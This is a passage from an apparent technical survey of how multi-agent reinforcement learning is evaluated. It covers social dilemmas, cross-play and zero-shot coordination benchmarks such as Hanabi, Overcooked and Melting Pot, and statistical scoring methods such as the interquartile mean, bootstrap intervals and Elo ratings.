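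The players learned independently, each with its own reward. Changing only the game's conditions changed how much they cooperated. In Gathering, they used the beam more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. In Wolfpack, they hunted together more when the group reward was higher or when a partner could be farther away and still count toward it.

To find out which dilemma the players faced, the researchers then did the following:

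1. They trained players under conditions that led to low or high aggression (in Wolfpack, to hunting together or alone) and labelled the resulting policies "cooperate" and "defect".
2. They let pairs of these policies play full episodes against each other.
3. They averaged the returns to estimate $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$, and checked the inequalities.

Most of the social dilemmas found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced all three games in the table above, depending on the settings. A weakness of the method is that policies trained under different conditions can also differ in skill. A player trained where apples were plentiful may do badly against an aggressive one partly because it never had to compete for apples.

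Giving the players larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A more capable learner is therefore not necessarily more cooperative, and a payoff matrix can't capture this effect.

### Coopetition-Gym

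*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) tests rewards similar to the three in the first table, on a larger scale. The benchmark has 20 environments with two to six agents, such as business partners or developers on a shared platform. At each step, every agent chooses how much to cooperate, from zero to a maximum. In some environments, trust also changes over time, and falls three times as fast as it grows. If trust is at 0.5, a strong sign of cooperation raises it to 0.55, and an equally strong sign of defection lowers it to 0.35.

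The environment first works out each agent's payoff $\pi_i$. The researchers then choose one of three rewards:

- private: the agent's own payoff, $\pi_i$
- cooperative: the average payoff of all agents
- integrated: $\pi_i + \sum_{j \neq i} D_{ij}\,\pi_j$, where $D_{ij}$ is the weight agent $i$ puts on agent $j$'s payoff (some environments add a term for trust, loyalty or reciprocity)

In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating becomes the better choice once this weight exceeds one third, because then $3 + 3D > 4$ and $4D > 1 + D$. Pant and Yu set the weights for a joint venture between Samsung and Sony at 0.86 for Sony and 0.64 for Samsung, which would be high enough for both to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

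Pant and Yu trained 16 methods with each reward. In 11 of the 20 environments, the leading method changed between private and integrated rewards. In the environment modelled on Apple's App Store, for example, the best independent learner beat the best method with centralised training by 8.1% under private rewards, but trailed by 1.7% under integrated rewards and 3.5% under cooperative ones. The pattern held when they added more training runs. (One passage of the paper gives the opposite direction, but the detailed results and the figure support the one reported here.) The last two gaps are small, but a ranking under one reward is weak evidence of the ranking under another.

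Returns under private and integrated rewards are not comparable. Pant and Yu calculate the share of the integrated return that comes from the partners' payoffs, as $(\text{integrated} - \text{private})/\text{integrated}$. Suppose $n$ agents each earn a payoff of 10 and put a weight of 1 on one another. Each agent's integrated return is then $10n$, and the share is $1 - 1/n$, even if the agents behave as they would with private rewards. Pant and Yu report roughly this relation for their group-production environments, so the share may result more from the formula than from any change in behaviour.

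The reward can also determine whether training works. On an environment modelled on the Apache software project, MADDPG and two related methods broke down numerically in every run with integrated or cooperative rewards, but 35 of 39 runs with private rewards succeeded. In a shorter control experiment, all 135 runs broke down regardless of the reward. The instability therefore doesn't come from the reward alone, although the reward affects whether longer runs succeed despite it.

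### What an average return can hide

In a cooperative task, the team's return is a complete score, because every agent receives the same reward. In a mixed-motive task, the average can conceal who gained and how. Suppose two pairs play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma:

| Pair | What they do | Returns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A always cooperates, B always defects | 0 and 40 | 20 |
| 2 | Both cooperate in five rounds and defect in five | 20 and 20 | 20 |

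The averages are the same, but in pair 1 one player exploits the other. The simplest remedy is to report each agent's return. For larger groups, researchers can use the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2n \sum_i R_i}$$

Here $R_i$ is agent $i$'s return and $n$ is the number of agents. Pair 1 has $G = 80/160 = 0.5$, the highest possible value for two agents, and pair 2 has $G = 0$. The measure makes sense only if no return is negative. It should also be calculated for each episode and then averaged, because two agents that take turns exploiting each other have equal returns in the long run.

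Equal returns don't show that agents cooperate. Two aggressive players in Gathering may remove each other from the game equally often, and each then gets some time alone with the apples. The Gini coefficient of their returns would be close to zero. Leibo and colleagues therefore also record how often players use the beam in Gathering and how many wolves are present at each capture in Wolfpack.

Another test is whether an agent can gain by cooperating less. Pant and Yu let one agent halve its cooperation while the others keep theirs, and call the result exploitative if that agent gains and the others lose. In a separate test, agents cooperated at first and defected late in the episode, and none of the 504 attempts was exploitative. Reducing cooperation gradually over the last fifth of the episode worked in 6 of the 20 environments, but the gain was at most 0.41%.

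These tests use fixed actions instead of trained policies, so the halving test gave the same result for every learning method. It measures whether an environment allows exploitation, not whether a particular agent exploits others or lets them exploit it. To measure that, researchers have to pair the trained agent with a partner that defects and record both returns. Melting Pot partly does this by testing agents alongside others they didn't train with.

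## Can agents work with partners they have not trained with?

Most of the cooperative scores so far come from self-play, in which agents are tested with the partners they trained with. Such agents can settle on conventions that other agents don't know. In the Prediction Game, for example, scores fell by about half when scripted partners joined. Cross-play tests an agent with partners from other training runs or other methods.

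Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players who can't talk each pull one lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. A match is worth 1 on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. A pair that trains together through self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 every time. Players from two different training runs may have settled on different levers, so they match with probability 1/9 and their expected score is about 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, but players trained through self-play never learn to choose it.

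Zero-shot coordination is the problem of designing a learning method whose agents can work with strangers from the first move. The designers may agree on the method beforehand, but not on what the agents will do. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins an unfamiliar team, such as a robot joining a football side, and learns its teammates' habits while playing. Those teammates can be of any kind, whereas zero-shot coordination assumes that they also prepared to work with strangers. *PC3D* (Akman and Kucharski, 2026) distinguishes ad hoc teamwork from a related problem in which team size varies between episodes.

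### Reading a cross-play matrix

Suppose researchers train a two-player team three times with the same method and different random seeds. They then pair the first player from each run with the second player from each run. The scores are invented:

| First player from | Second player from run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 24 | 2 | 5 |
| Run B | 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Run C | 1 | 3 | 25 |

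If $M_{ij}$ is the score of the first player from run $i$ with the second player from run $j$, and there are $S$ runs, the averages are

$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i M_{ii}, \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij}.$$

The diagonal entries average $72/3 = 24$, which is the self-play score, and the other six average $18/6 = 3$, which is the cross-play score. The gap of 21 shows that every run learned to play well, but only with its own partner. A small gap indicates good coordination only if the scores are also high, because agents that score 3 with every partner, including their own, have no gap.

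The average can also be misleading. Each run appears in four of the six off-diagonal entries, so one bad run can distort most of them. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) found that cross-play scores tend to form several clusters, so a few runs may miss some clusters. In one of their set-ups, three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest.

Agents built by separate teams would differ in their code as well as their random seeds. Wolski and colleagues therefore trained agents with 22 variants of one method, changing the network type, the learning-rate schedule and other details. They dropped the 11 variants with poor self-play scores. In Yokai, a cooperative card game, the other 11 averaged 4.89 in cross-play when partners came from the same variant and 4.85 when they came from different variants. This is good evidence that different seeds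 are an adequate substitute for different code, though only for one method and one game.

### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25. Players can see everyone's hand except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. If a player plays a wrong card, the team loses one of its three lives.

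Partners can agree that a hint means more than its literal content. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a hint of "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. This works well in self-play, but a partner unfamiliar with the convention would learn only which cards are blue and might play the wrong one.

Three methods try to prevent private conventions:

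- **Other-Play**, by Hu and colleagues, shows each agent the game with the colours randomly relabelled, so one agent's blue may be the other's red. "Blue means leftmost" then stops working. Formally, training maximises $\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$, the expected return when a random relabelling $\phi$ changes the partner's policy. The designer has to know in advance which relabellings leave the game unchanged.
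- **Off-Belief Learning** makes agents interpret past moves as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them. At the first level that policy acts at random, so a hint means only what it literally says. Each later level takes the previous one as its reference. The method needs access to the simulator and a lot of computation.
- **High-entropy IPPO** is ordinary IPPO with a larger bonus for varied actions. With a large enough bonus, the agents tend to treat equivalent colours alike.

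*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play in three-player games. Relabelling colours doesn't remove every convention, since one like "any colour hint means leftmost" still works afterwards. First-level Off-Belief agents scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, so they did worse than Other-Play in self-play but almost as well with unfamiliar partners as with their own.

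The gap in two-player Hanabi has since practically closed. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, also tested agents with two kinds of outside partner. The first is a group of bots that learned from records of human games. The second is Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows H-group conventions, a written set of rules that many human players use.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With human-trained bots | With Will-Hanabi |
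|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy IPPO | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the H-group rules | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| IPPO guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High-entropy IPPO scores almost the same in cross-play as in self-play, but it did worse than plain IPPO with the human-trained bots. Its runs reliably arrive at the same style of play, which doesn't suit bots that learned from people. Cross-play between runs of one method can't detect this mismatch, so Chirra and colleagues call a high cross-play score necessary but not sufficient. They count a game as 0 if the team loses all its lives, so the averages of 4 and 5 with Will-Hanabi probably include many such games.

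The last three rows involve large language models. A model writes a program that plays Hanabi, tests it in self-play and revises it for up to two hours. The finished program then plays without the model. These programs scored about four points less in self-play than the trained networks but were much better partners for the Will-Hanabi bot, especially when the model had read the bot's rules. For the last row, Chirra and colleagues trained a network in self-play with a penalty for departing from such a program's moves. This network scored high in self-play and had the best results with both outside partners.

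### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues turned the cooking game Overcooked into a benchmark in 2019. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it for a shared reward. Agents trained in self-play did well with each other but worse with humans. According to Hawili and colleagues, the agents used only one of the two pots in recorded games, while humans used both.

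Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found similar problems when they played with the published agents. In the simplest kitchen, if the human left plates on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner or keep putting down and picking up the same onion. The researchers suspected that this happened because the agents had never been in such a situation, not because they disagreed with the human about conventions.

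A small game of theirs shows the difference. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two numbered bulbs, depending on the pet. The number is always odd for one pet and even for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the pet. Alice's choice of button doesn't matter, but Bob failed with unfamiliar Alices because he had seen only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

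To test the same explanation in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with this procedure:

1. Every pair of agents plays together, and the researchers save every tenth state.
2. Each agent continues training in self-play, but every episode starts from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. The researchers repeat both steps ten times, with the same total training as for ordinary agents.

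| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Self-play with saved states | Cross-play with saved states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the five kitchens had no gap to begin with. Saved states cut the gap from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination, from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit, and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failures occur because agents see too few states in training, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The evidence for their explanation of the failures is strong in Forced Coordination but weaker in Coordination Ring, where cross-play scores doubled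 but some other problem evidently remains.

The saved states also came from games among the same ten agents that later met in the test, so the agents had practised in situations their future partners helped create. This is a reasonable way to find the cause of the failures, but it doesn't show how the agents would do with partners from outside the group.

### OvercookedV2

The new version adds hidden information. Each cook sees only the area within a set distance. Each episode has a random three-ingredient recipe, shown on a block that only nearby cooks can see, and cooks can lose points for a wrong dish. Starting positions can also be random. Tessera and colleagues' audit found private information flow in far more V2 than V1 layouts, which is consistent with this design.

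Gessler and colleagues built three kinds of kitchen, each in two versions:

- In **Grounded Coordination**, only one cook can see the recipe. That cook can press a button that shows it to the partner, but each press costs points.
- In **Test-Time Protocol Formation**, there is no button, but the cooks learn whether a delivery was correct. Strangers have to work out a set of signals as they play.
- In **Demo Cook**, there is no button or feedback, so one cook has to show the other the recipe by putting the right ingredients in the pot.

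The table shows results for ordinary self-play training, the best cross-play score among the four methods Gessler and colleagues tried, and results for programs GPT-6 Astra wrote for Chirra and colleagues.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Best cross-play in 2025 | GPT-6 Astra self-play | GPT-6 Astra cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 138 | 137 |
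| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 6 | 152 | 150 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | 6 | 161 | 155 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 214 | 177 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 198 | 191 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 213 | 211 |

Ordinary agents used signals such as an ingredient on the middle counter. With a partner they had not trained with, some stalled completely and others kept delivering the wrong dish. Training from saved states helped a lot only in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, so seeing more states is not enough here. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a collection of self-play agents and their earlier versions, got the best 2025 score in four of the six kitchens. But its agents also scored poorly in self-play, for example 35 in the simple Test-Time kitchen.

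The 2026 results show that Gessler and colleagues were too pessimistic in concluding that these kitchens need fundamentally new methods that can adapt during play. GPT-6 Astra's programs did well even in the Test-Time kitchens, where partners have to agree on signals during play. Claude Fable 5.1's programs did better still in the wide Test-Time kitchen, scoring 218 in cross-play.

Programs written by the same language model draw on the same knowledge from its training, so Chirra and colleagues checked whether this explained the scores. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens or describe their challenges, although both Claude models could name them all. Programs by different models also worked together, and scored higher than the best earlier cross-play results. Each run used a differently worded prompt, so identical instructions don't explain the agreement either. However, the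 models received written rules and were told to prepare for unfamiliar partners, whereas the 2025 agents had to learn everything from reward. The comparison therefore shows that the kitchens are solvable, but not that one learning algorithm is better than another.

### Melting Pot

In Hanabi and Overcooked, unfamiliar partners share the agent's goal, but in Melting Pot they may be selfish, stubborn or willing to return a favour. Melting Pot calls the agents being tested the focal population and the unfamiliar agents, which the focal agents never meet in training, the background population. Each scenario combines a physical environment with a particular background population. Melting Pot has more than 50 physical environments and more than 250 scenarios.

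Melting Pot tests whether agents generalise to new partners in an environment they know from training. The focal agents are the majority in "resident" scenarios, where they have to cope with a few visitors, and the minority in "visitor" scenarios, where they have to fit in with the others.

The score is the per-capita return of the $m$ focal agents:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{focal}} R_i$$

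Suppose two focal agents earn 30 and 10, and a background agent earns 20. The score is the focal agents' average return, 20. If the focal agents drive the background agent away, so that it earns nothing, and then earn 30 and 20, the score rises to 25, although the group's total return falls from 60 to 50.

Unfamiliar partners can also earn most of an agent's score. In one kitchen scenario in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), agents trained with a standard method scored 211.7, and agents acting at random scored 198.6. The trained agents scored 0 in self-play in the same kitchen. Most of the 211.7 points presumably came from the background cooks, so a raw score means little without the random agents' score for comparison.

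*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition in four mixed-motive environments with 7 to 16 players each. In Clean Up, for example, everyone benefits if some players spend time cleaning instead of collecting rewards, and one of the background bots cleans only when others do. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and 23 teams reached the final test on 51 held-out scenarios. Eight of them scored higher than the best earlier baseline.

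The winner used hand-written rules for each environment, including a search for the shortest route and a way to tell focal agents from background agents. The top two teams did very well in a few environments and badly in others. High-scoring teams also often left the background agents with low returns. In one video, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. This behaviour is consistent with the score, which does not include background agents' returns. Trivedi and colleagues suggest also reporting those returns and ranking entries by environment.

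In *Beyond the high score* (2025), Tešić, Zhao and colleagues re-analysed the results with a statistical model that uses labels for the social skills each scenario demands, such as reciprocity. The best entries did especially well in scenarios that demanded none of these skills, and some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The finding is tentative, because some skills appear in few scenarios and the labels predicted some entries' scores poorly. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest in 2024 that used language-model agents and again tested them in unfamiliar situations.

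### Strangers and a human in MARL-BattleGrounds

Hawili and colleagues replaced one agent at a time in their strongest team, five agents trained with recurrent IPPO. Each replacement had learned the same role with another method. Five roles and five other methods gave 25 new teams, each with one agent that the other four had not trained with. Each new team played 200 games against each of nine opponents, from the same starting positions as the original team.

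The team did worse when 24 of the 25 strangers, agents it had not trained with, replaced one of its members. The drop ranged from 0.8 to 7.2 points per game, where 20 points wins. With four of the strangers, the previously winning team lost more games than it won. The team did worse with strangers that stood farther from their teammates, especially in roles whose healing or protection reaches only nearby allies. The four original teammates hardly changed where they stood. The team's healer also served 19 of the 20 strangers in other roles worse than the agents they had replaced.

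Recurrent IPPO had won the benchmark's first tournament, so the unfamiliar partners also came from weaker teams, and their lower skill may explain part of the drop in performance. The pattern in their positions suggests that coordination matters too. Replacing an agent with one from another run of recurrent IPPO would help separate the effects of skill and coordination.

In a second experiment, a human expert played the Mage, a fragile long-range attacker, beside four of the recurrent IPPO agents. The team won two of three games, with 45 kills to 36 deaths. On a scale from 1 to 7, the expert gave a 1 for how smoothly the team worked, how predictable it was and how much they trusted it, and a 7 for their own share of the work. The expert reported a workload of 57.5 out of 100, compared with 22.5 when playing alone against the recurrent IPPO team. Hawili and colleagues point to a similar result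 in Hanabi, where people rated a learned partner far below a rule-based one although the scores were no different.

The experiment was small, with one person playing three games with the agents and giving one set of ratings. The expert is also the game's lead developer, so a novice might have judged the agents differently. The win rate is very uncertain too, since a partnership that wins 30% of its games would win exactly two out of three about 19% of the time, and one that wins 90% would do so about 24% of the time. The experiment shows that winning and being a good partner don't always go together, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

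### When a self-play score is enough

A warehouse that buys all its robots from one supplier can train them together and keep them together. Private conventions then do no harm, and self-play is the right test. The self-play score doesn't measure how well the robots would work with a newly trained replacement or a person.

A higher self-play score doesn't make success with strangers more likely. Chirra and colleagues asked language models of different ability to write OvercookedV2 programs, once to maximise the self-play score and once to do well with strangers. When asked to maximise self-play, the more capable models wrote programs with higher self-play scores but a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. When asked to do well with strangers, the more capable models did better with them. The instruction mattered as well as the models' ability, and self-play scores on Hanabi, Overcooked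 or SMAC reward only the goal of maximising self-play.

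## How are methods scored and compared?

A method's score depends partly on how long researchers train it, how carefully they tune its settings, how often they test it and which result they report. An evaluation protocol fixes these choices in advance, so that a difference between two scores reflects a difference between the methods.

In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) checked how 75 papers published from 2016 to 2022 scored and compared methods, and proposed a standard protocol.

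| What the protocol fixes | Proposed default | Papers that reported it, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Training budget | 2 million steps for off-policy methods, 20 million for on-policy methods | 65 |
| Tuning budget | The same amount of computing for every method | Not counted |
| Independent training runs (random seeds) | 10 | 53 |
| Evaluation interval | A test every 10,000 steps | 20 |
| Episodes per test | 32 | 26 |
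| Metric | Return, plus the benchmark's own measure, such as win rate | Not counted |
| Aggregation over runs | Mean for one scenario, interquartile mean for several | 54 |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals | 49 |

Off-policy methods such as QMIX learn from stored experience, while on-policy methods such as MAPPO learn only from their latest games and so need to play more games. The extra games they are given usually add little time on a fast simulator, but the two groups then learn from different amounts of experience.

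The amount of tuning each method gets affects the comparison because most methods are sensitive to their settings. If researchers try 50 settings for their own method but copy an older method's settings from another paper, some of their method's lead probably comes from the extra tuning.

Reporting the best test result from training can also overstate a team's performance. Suppose a team's true win rate is 50% throughout training, and researchers test it on 32 games every 10,000 steps. In 2 million steps they run 200 tests, and the highest win rate among them will be about 75% by chance. The protocol therefore takes the best policy found in training, plays 320 new episodes with it, and reports the result of those episodes.

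Gorsane and colleagues also found that papers reported very different scores for QMIX on the same SMAC maps. On MMM2, benchmark version and training length explained part of the difference, but papers that matched on both still reported different scores. Only 36 of the 75 papers had public code, which makes such differences hard to trace.

Only one of the 75 papers used a statistical test, though some newer papers do. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the best method on each map with every other method and bolds all win rates that don't differ significantly from the best. With few training runs, though, even a clearly worse method can fail to differ significantly, so shared bolding is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

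### Six maps out of fourteen

Of the 75 papers, 37 tested on only one environment, and 13 of those used only SMAC. Researchers often consider testing on SMAC alone acceptable because it has many maps, but most papers use just a few of them, and there is no rule for choosing them.

Gorsane and colleagues showed that the choice of maps can change the result of a comparison, using data from SMAC's original 2019 comparison, which had five runs per method. Across all 14 maps, QMIX performed better than VDN and learned faster. Across just six of them (corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 2s_vs_1sc, 6h_vs_8z, bane_vs_bane and 3s_vs_5z), there was no difference in final performance, and VDN learned faster.

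They picked these six maps to demonstrate the danger, but the number of maps and the mix of difficulty are typical of the literature. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps out of 14, so researchers who choose after seeing their results have many chances to find a flattering set, even without meaning to.

Two of the six maps probably explain much of this. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) reports that QMIX failed to solve 6h_vs_8z and corridor, and a method can't outperform others on a map where it learns nothing.

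Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, found the same effect on Atari, a single-agent benchmark of old video games. The ranking of two well-known methods, DQN and Rainbow, can change depending on which games the comparison includes. To prevent this, Gorsane and colleagues propose that a benchmark's designers name a fixed set of scenarios that everyone has to use.

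### The interquartile mean

Suppose a method has these win rates in eight training runs, four on an easy map and four on a hard one:

- Easy map: 74, 76, 80, 82
- Hard map: 4, 58, 60, 70

In order, the scores are 4, 58, 60, 70, 74, 76, 80 and 82. The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, here two scores each, and averages the rest:

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{60 + 70 + 74 + 76}{4} = 70$$

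The one failed run pulls the ordinary mean down to 63. If that run had scored 50 instead of 4, the mean would be almost 69, while the interquartile mean would still be 70. The median, 72, would not change either, but it uses only the middle two scores, so it varies more from one set of runs to the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that the interquartile mean needs fewer runs than the median to reach a small uncertainty.

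The interquartile mean can hide failures. A method that breaks down in a quarter of its runs can have the same score as one that never does, and that difference matters to someone who will train a real team of robots only once. Results should therefore include the individual runs alongside the average.

Scores from different scenarios also need a common scale. Gorsane and colleagues rescale each return $G$ to $(G - \min)/(\max - \min)$, where the minimum and maximum come from all the methods in the comparison. If three methods have returns of 20, 18 and 10, the second gets $(18-10)/(20-10) = 0.8$. Without the weakest method, the second would have the minimum return and get 0. Like POGEMA's scores, these are meaningful only within one comparison.

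### The stratified bootstrap

A confidence interval shows how much the interquartile mean might change if the researchers trained everything again. They usually can't afford to do that, so they simulate it by drawing from the scores they have:

1. From the four easy-map scores, draw four at random, putting each one back after drawing it. The result might be 74, 80, 80 and 82.
2. Do the same with the four hard-map scores, which might give 4, 58, 58 and 70.
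3. Compute the interquartile mean of these eight scores. Here it is $(58 + 70 + 74 + 80)/4 = 70.5$.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The bootstrap is stratified because it draws separately for each map, so every simulated experiment has four easy runs and four hard ones. This example is small enough to go through all 65,536 possible draws, which give an interval of 54 to 74. The interval extends much further below 70 than above it because some draws contain the failed run several times.

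Bootstrap confidence intervals are too narrow with as few as three runs per scenario, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still recommends the bootstrap as the default, but notes that it generally needs more data than methods that assume a particular distribution of scores.

The interval also covers only the scenarios in the experiment. The six-map comparison of QMIX and VDN used the same statistical tools, which did not protect against a misleading choice of maps.

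### Why one fixed opponent misleads

In competitive games, the score also depends on the opponent. Suppose three teams play against a benchmark's built-in bot and against one another. These are invented win rates:

| Team | Against the bot | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average against the other teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | – | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| B | 80% | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
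| C | 60% | 70% | 40% | – | 55% |

Team A does best against the bot but loses to both other teams. It may be exploiting a weakness that only the bot has. Some entries in the Neural MMO competition similarly lost their lead when they played other participants.

Having every team play every other team is better, but the ranking then depends on which teams take part. If two more teams that play just like A joined the games above, C would average 62.5% and overtake B, although neither B nor C had changed.

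### MARL-BattleGrounds: the game

MARL-BattleGrounds replaces the single opponent with a field of nine. In its five-a-side battles, each of the five agents has a different role:

| Role | Health | Basic ability | Effect that is always on | Special ability, once every 30 game steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mage | 80 | 13 damage | Nearby teammates deal 15% more damage | Deals 50% more damage for 5 steps |
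| Warrior | 200 | 8 damage, only at close range | Nearby teammates take 15% less damage | Rushes at a distant enemy, hurts it and stuns it for 1 step |
| Hunter | 100 | 6 damage, and slows the enemy | Sees farthest | Traps an enemy for 4 steps, but any damage frees it |
| Rogue | 100 | 12 damage, only at close range | Moves 30% faster | 36 damage, and halves the enemy's healing for 4 steps |
| Priest | 100 | Heals 8 | Its heals protect against strong slowing | Heals a teammate completely in most cases |

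The roles depend on one another. A Hunter's trap, for example, is useful only if teammates hold their fire or time their attacks well. An agent chooses one of nine moves, one of eleven targets (including none) and whether to use its special ability, which makes 198 combinations. Dead agents return in waves every five steps.

Obstacles block sight, but by default each agent also receives what its living teammates see. So agents don't have to work out one another's information, unlike in SMACv2's Extended Partial Observability challenge. The hidden information is mainly about enemies that nobody on the team can see.

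The game has 52 hand-made maps, each with mirrored halves so that neither side has an advantage. Agents train on 42 of them. Researchers use five more for validation, to choose settings and decide which saved version of a policy to keep, and the last five for the final test. This split is stricter than SMAC's practice of training and testing on the same map, but the test maps are still new instances of the same kind of problem.

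### Equal budgets and Elo ratings

Hawili and colleagues held a first tournament between six learned teams and three scripted ones. Each pair played 200 games on the test maps and swapped starting ends halfway, for a total of 7,200 games. The learned teams came from recurrent and feed-forward versions of IPPO and MAPPO, from QMIX, and from PQN combined with VDN. All six trained for about 250 million game steps against the same mixture of opponents.

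The training budget strongly affected how the teams ranked. After 40 million steps, every learned team lost to the scripted teams on points, and QMIX came closest, losing by an average of 1.7 points per game. After 250 million steps, all six learned teams ranked above all three scripted ones, and recurrent IPPO finished first.

The final ranking uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. Leaving out draws, the probability that a team with rating $R_A$ beats one with rating $R_B$ is

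$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A team rated 200 points above its opponent wins about 76% of their decisive games, since $1/(1 + 10^{-200/400}) \approx 0.76$. The field's average rating is always 1,200, so Recurrent IPPO, rated 1,441, should win about 80% of decisive games against an average entrant. If stronger teams join, its rating will fall even if it plays exactly as before.

The ratings have three weaknesses:

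- **One training run per team.** The 95% intervals show how much a rating would change if the same trained teams played new games. They don't show what would happen if the researchers trained the teams again. For most of the methods, Hawili and colleagues had picked the strongest of several shorter runs and continued only that one, so the ranking compares nine particular teams and is weaker evidence about the methods behind them. Continuing the six chosen runs took 23.4 hours of graphics-card time, so ten long runs for each method would have taken about ten days on one card.
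- **Unequal tuning.** The researchers used 54 short runs to tune all the methods, and then 30 more for QMIX and PQN with VDN only. Recurrent IPPO won without this extra tuning, so its lead over those two is probably not a product of the search.
- **Familiar opponents.** The learned teams trained against two of the three scripted teams in 5% of their games. This may have helped them in the tournament, although those two finished below the learned teams just as the third did.

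A single rating also can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so it helps to look at the results for each pair.

Monthly tournaments are due to start in January 2027. Each research team will submit a training script, which the organisers will run once on one graphics card for at most 255 million game steps and eight hours. They will draw the seed for the test games after training. A new entry that rates higher than the weakest of the nine entrants will replace it. The organisers will release every entry, with its code, for others to train against.

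A highly rated team may still play poorly in absolute terms. The game's lead developer played three games against the recurrent IPPO team, controlling all five agents, and won 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. The developer used 89% of special abilities within four steps of a teammate's, compared with 57% for recurrent IPPO, which is about the rate expected by chance. The comparison is not quite fair, because one person made all five decisions with unlimited time to think, while each agent decides separately.

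The software also records 11,192 measurements per game, which can show what strong teams do differently, but testing so many makes chance findings likely. Hawili and colleagues compared 138 team measures with the Elo ratings, and about seven would look significant at the usual 5% level even if none were related to the ratings. After correcting for this, the only reliable pattern they found was that the scripted teams relied far more on the Warrior's special ability for their kills. They treat the other patterns, such as stronger teams tending to stand closer together, as exploratory.

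### Eight endgame scenarios

MARL-BattleGrounds also has eight hand-made positions that resemble chess puzzles. In each, a team that is close to losing must beat a scripted opponent within 5 or 10 game steps. In one position, the Hunter, who serves as bait for the enemy Warrior, must trap the enemy Rogue and then stop shooting. The Priest must keep healing the Hunter, and the Mage must kill all three enemies in the right order. The designers checked a winning sequence of moves for each position.

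The nine entrants together won 23 of 18,432 games, and none did significantly better than an agent that chose legal actions at random. In five of the eight positions, the enemy needed only one more kill to win, and nearly all the defeats came within two steps because the enemy immediately killed a weakened teammate.

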